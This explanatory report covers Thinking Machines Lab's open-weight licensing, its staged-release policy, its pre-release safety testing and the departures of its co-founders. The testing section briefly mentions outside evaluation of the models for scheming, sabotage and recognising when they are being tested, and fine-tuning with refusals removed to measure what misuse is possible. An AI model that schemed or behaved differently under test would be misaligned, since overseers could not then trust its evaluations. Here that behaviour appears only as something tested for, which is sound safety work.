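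The complaint is justified. Apache 2.0 grants permissions irrevocably, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that the lab can rewrite at will. It is unclear whether the license or the policy would prevail in court, so a cautious company would have to follow the policy's stricter terms. Those terms also fall short of the full ownership that the lab called for in its July essay. One clause forbids attempts to remove the model's safety measures. Read literally, it could stop outside safety researchers from running experiments that the lab wants them to run, unless they get written permission.

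### The policy on releasing weights

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines Lab published after the first two Inkling releases, explains how the company means to decide what to release. It argues that the danger of releasing a model depends on both the model and how well prepared society is. Its main example is computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Defenders could use such a model to fix flaws before anyone exploited them, but attackers could use it to break into the many systems whose owners had not yet installed the fixes.

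The lab proposes to release models in stages. A model might start with hosted use by a limited group, then move to monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and only then become available for download. Before that last stage, defenders could repair their systems, vetted researchers could examine the model's inner workings, and the lab could look for misuse while it could still stop it. At each stage, the lab would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Some models might never become downloadable.

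Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the lab tested the models for weapons and cyberattack capabilities, general misuse, and how they handled harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It also brought in four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for breaches of the lab's model specification. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as those about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

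Because users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, the lab also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do. It found that these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded from all these tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

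The lab was right to test with the safeguards removed, since a determined attacker would remove them. But it described the results of its weapons and cyberattack tests without giving scores, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to causing concern. Inkling's model card also does not set out the specification that Scale AI used, although the lab pledged at launch to share such documents.

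Risk can also build up if every developer judges new models against those already available, because each release can add a little risk and then become part of the baseline for the next. The lab partly anticipated this objection. It wrote that finding no new dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use. Even so, its conclusion depended heavily on people already being able to download models at least as strong. The lab could not use that argument for a model ahead of all the others, and it acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

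The lab hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence in stronger models. It argues that much hazardous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. Early experiments by other groups support the idea, but a capable model might infer the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on this and related problems, such as safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The grants contribute to outside safety research, though they come as credit for the lab's own product.

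OpenAI tried an earlier form of staged release in 2019, the year after Murati joined. That February it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

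Thinking Machines Lab stages its releases by type of access, with hosted access before weights, rather than by model size. This lets it observe how people use the same model it plans to release. But it has moved much faster than OpenAI did, releasing Inkling's weights on launch day and planning only about a week of hosted access for Inkling 2 Small while outside testers finished their work. A week may be enough to complete a test, but it leaves little time for defenders to prepare or for the lab to notice patterns of misuse.

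A staged release can also stop before the weights are released. OpenAI offered hosted access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020 and never released the weights. Thinking Machines Lab earns money from hosted fine-tuning, so it would have a commercial reason to offer a very strong model only through hosted access. Clear criteria would help outsiders judge whether such a decision was about safety. The lab has promised a more detailed framework, including the conditions under which it would halt a release. When it launched Inkling 2 Small in November, it still referred readers to the original post, where it had not specified what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

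## Where the founders went next, and what can be inferred from exits

Between October 2025 and July 2026, four of Thinking Machines Lab's six co-founders left, three of them before the lab had released a model of its own. All four went to OpenAI or Meta, and one has since moved to Google. They took some of the expertise Murati had gathered back to the few large companies where, according to her lab, too much of it was already concentrated.

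### The co-founders who left

Andrew Tulloch was the first to leave, joining Meta in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal had reported that summer that he turned down a Meta offer worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. He stayed at Meta for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person briefed on the matter, who said that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models in September. His reasons and next step were unclear.

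On 14 January 2026 Murati wrote on X that the lab had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. She replaced him with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks. Chintala had joined from Meta late in 2025. Fifty-eight minutes after Murati's post, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on the lab's founding team, were returning with him.

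The two companies explained Zoph's exit differently. A person with knowledge of the situation told The Information that Murati had told staff the lab fired him for "unethical conduct". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) reported that Simo wrote on X that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". In a memo to OpenAI staff, she added that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Zoph goes slightly further, saying Murati fired him only after he had given notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026).

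In both accounts, Murati ended Zoph's employment, but they differ on her reason. Zoph could have been in talks with OpenAI for weeks and also have been fired for misconduct. Neither company has published evidence that would settle the disagreement, and each had an interest in its own version, since Murati was trying to raise money and Simo was defending a hire.

The next day, at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) offers explanations other than Zoph's conduct. Young labs can give founders shares that may one day be worth billions, but they cannot match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay, and their shares take longer to turn into money. They may also struggle to get enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with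 the lab's staff said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, but said the lab had recently resolved it. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but OpenAI's spending makes the point about money believable. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report of OpenAI retention bonuses as high as $1.5 million.

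Kahn and Goldman also suggested that the three returning researchers might want to build products, because they would work under Simo rather than OpenAI's head of research. Zoph's later career gives this only weak support. He ran enterprise sales at OpenAI and left in June after five months, according to Fortune (2026). In late August he said he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research (Reuters, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, 2026). He had spent six years at Google before he first joined OpenAI, so this was his second return to a former employer that year.

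Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in late July 2026, saying her health could no longer sustain the workload. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that she had wanted a more focused role than co-founder, which would explain how she could leave over the workload and return to OpenAI so quickly.

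Metz may also have moved again. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), an automated compilation of press reports, lists him as moving from OpenAI to Meta in August, but this is unconfirmed. Of the six co-founders, Murati and John Schulman remain at the lab as of December 2026.

### McGrew's company

Bob McGrew never joined Murati, and in 2025 he started Arda. The company's software uses a new product's design files to plan the order of assembly steps, the instructions for workers and the layout of the stations. He launched it publicly on 20 October 2026 with $232 million in funding and a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*). Its first customer, the weapons maker Anduril, found that producing basic work instructions now takes 15 minutes instead of ten hours. McGrew eventually wants automated lines that a factory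 can rearrange as quickly as it can retrain people.

Arda applies AI to one industry and does not compete with OpenAI to train the most capable general models. McGrew's exit therefore did not create another frontier lab, and his choice of business does not suggest that he disagreed with how OpenAI builds AI.

| Person | Stated reason for leaving OpenAI | Next employer | Place in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
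| Mira Murati | Time for her own exploration | Thinking Machines Lab | Thinking Machines Lab, chief executive |
| Bob McGrew | To take a break | Arda | Arda, founder |
| Barret Zoph | The next phase of his career | Thinking Machines Lab | Google DeepMind, vice president of research |
| John Schulman | More focus on alignment, hands-on work | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab, chief scientist |
| Lilian Weng | To reset and explore something new | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, recursive self-improvement |

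Only Schulman gave a reason for leaving that was specific enough to check against what he did next. He said he wanted to work on alignment, and his move to Anthropic fit that, but he soon left there too. The other four reasons would fit almost any later job.

### Leike and Sutskever

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is much easier to interpret. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed. Outsiders could partly check the complaint about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and Fortune reported soon after Leike left that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team, and before the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work, which is consistent with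 his complaint being sincere.

None of the three who left that September made a comparable charge. This is some evidence that they did not leave in protest over safety, since Leike had just shown that a senior person could make such a protest and find a good job within two weeks. The evidence is not strong, because people who agree with a criticism often let someone else voice it.

Ilya Sutskever's choice of company after OpenAI is better evidence of what he thought OpenAI lacked than his polite resignation note. When he resigned, six months after voting to fire Altman, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial" under its leaders, and he named Altman among them. The next month he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned a single product and promised to shield its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

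By that test, Murati's choice suggests a disagreement about who gets to shape AI. Her lab says its purpose is customisation and shared knowledge, and it was selling a product within eight months of its launch. Sutskever's company had released no model by January 2026, and Kahn and Goldman note that it too lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. A founding mission only partly protects a company from losing its founders to richer employers.

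### Why people leave politely

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers gave departing employees a financial reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May that employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

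Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual.

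Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned four months later, so the standard papers no longer explain their restraint. The exception for mutual promises could still apply, because senior executives often negotiate their own exit terms, and Murati was negotiating hers when she posted her note. It is not publicly known whether she agreed to a mutual promise. Confidentiality agreements also remained in force.

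Former staff also face pressures to stay quiet that do not depend on a contract. OpenAI was a private company, so they could generally cash out their shares only in sales it arranged, and a public attack during a funding round could have lowered the value of those shares. A founder also has to persuade investors and recruits, who may be wary of someone fighting a former employer. Zoph, Metz and Weng all returned to OpenAI within two years of leaving, which would have been harder if they had publicly denounced the company.

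All these pressures push towards politeness, so a critical note is better evidence than a friendly one. Murati, for example, thanked Altman when she left but described his management very differently under oath.

### Data on retention and movement

Most of the available figures describe the whole AI workforce or come from companies that sell data or invest in start-ups. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) maps moves between firms in three major markets. The researchers searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms and followed each person from one employer to the next. This method suits studies of whole industries but is too coarse for a question about a few dozen senior people, because it counts a technology chief's exit the same as a junior engineer's.

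An August 2026 analysis of moves among the large labs by the British firm Zeki Data found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers, while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing them (Fortune, 2026). Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that the lab's changing identity had made it less appealing. That summer the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore recruiting strongly less than two years after its own wave of exits.

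Keenable compiled publicly reported moves from January 2025 to 28 August 2026 and wrote that Thinking Machines Lab "churned hardest". The compilation lists only six moves to OpenAI, all in 2026. Zoph, Metz and Weng would make up half of those, and the total count of moves has varied from 14 to 51 between versions of the page. The page is useful as an index of news stories, but not for calculating rates.

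The most quoted retention rates are older and come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm:

| Company | Share of staff still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

The sample was staff hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described it as staff hired over the last two years, which would be a different group. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Part of that gap is probably because a small, fast-growing company hires many people from larger rivals and has few of its own to lose.

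If the sample was the one TechRepublic describes, the figures run only to early 2025 and cannot show how the September 2024 exits affected OpenAI. They also don't separate people who left in protest from those who left for more money. Thinking Machines Lab kept only two of its six co-founders for 18 months, but that rate is not comparable with the 67% because it covers six founders whom rivals are eager to hire, not a company's ordinary staff.

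### What leaving achieves

The favourable view of exits is that people carry knowledge with them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which drew heavily on Google Brain, and treats the movement of key people as a cause of some of the main shifts in the industry. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studies the movement of workers on a larger scale, using US job records from 2010 to 2023 that include about 1.2 million AI workers. It links two firms whenever one has hired at least one AI worker from the other within five years. Such a link shows that knowledge could have moved between the firms, but not that anything useful did or that the public learned anything.

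Thinking Machines Lab published some of what its staff knew, and engineers elsewhere used it. But the co-founders who later left took their knowledge to companies that publish less about their models. Hiring spreads know-how among a small set of employers, and wider access depends on what those employers choose to release.

Former employees can also act as a check by speaking freely. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate with safeguards like those of nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The clearest success is Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. Within a week of the first Vox report, OpenAI withdrew terms that had silenced former staff. His grievance was specific, supported by documents, and easy for the company to fix. Leike's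 broader complaint about priorities had no such visible result.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) makes the classic opposing argument. Members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first. His example was the Nigerian railways. Once dissatisfied customers could send their goods by lorry, the railways lost those who would have complained loudest, and service stayed bad. Hirschman qualified the argument after studying the East Germany of 1989, where mass emigration encouraged those who stayed to protest.

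OpenAI fits the original version fairly well. From inside, Murati could send a model through safety review, which no outsider could have done. In July 2026, the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and it merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a long line of such exits and disbanded teams. It is hard to tell cause from effect, because people also leave after they have lost the argument. Even Murati had not given the safety teams more time on GPT-4o, so the influence OpenAI lost with her may have been modest.

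A new company also adds a competitor. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that the late stages of building advanced AI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Exits keep adding competitors. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two colleagues left Google to found Discovery Loop, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab has probably added little to the race among the leading companies so far, because its models trail the best ones. That would change if the money and chips it is now seeking allowed it to catch up, and Murati would face the same pressure over launch dates that her teams faced at OpenAI.
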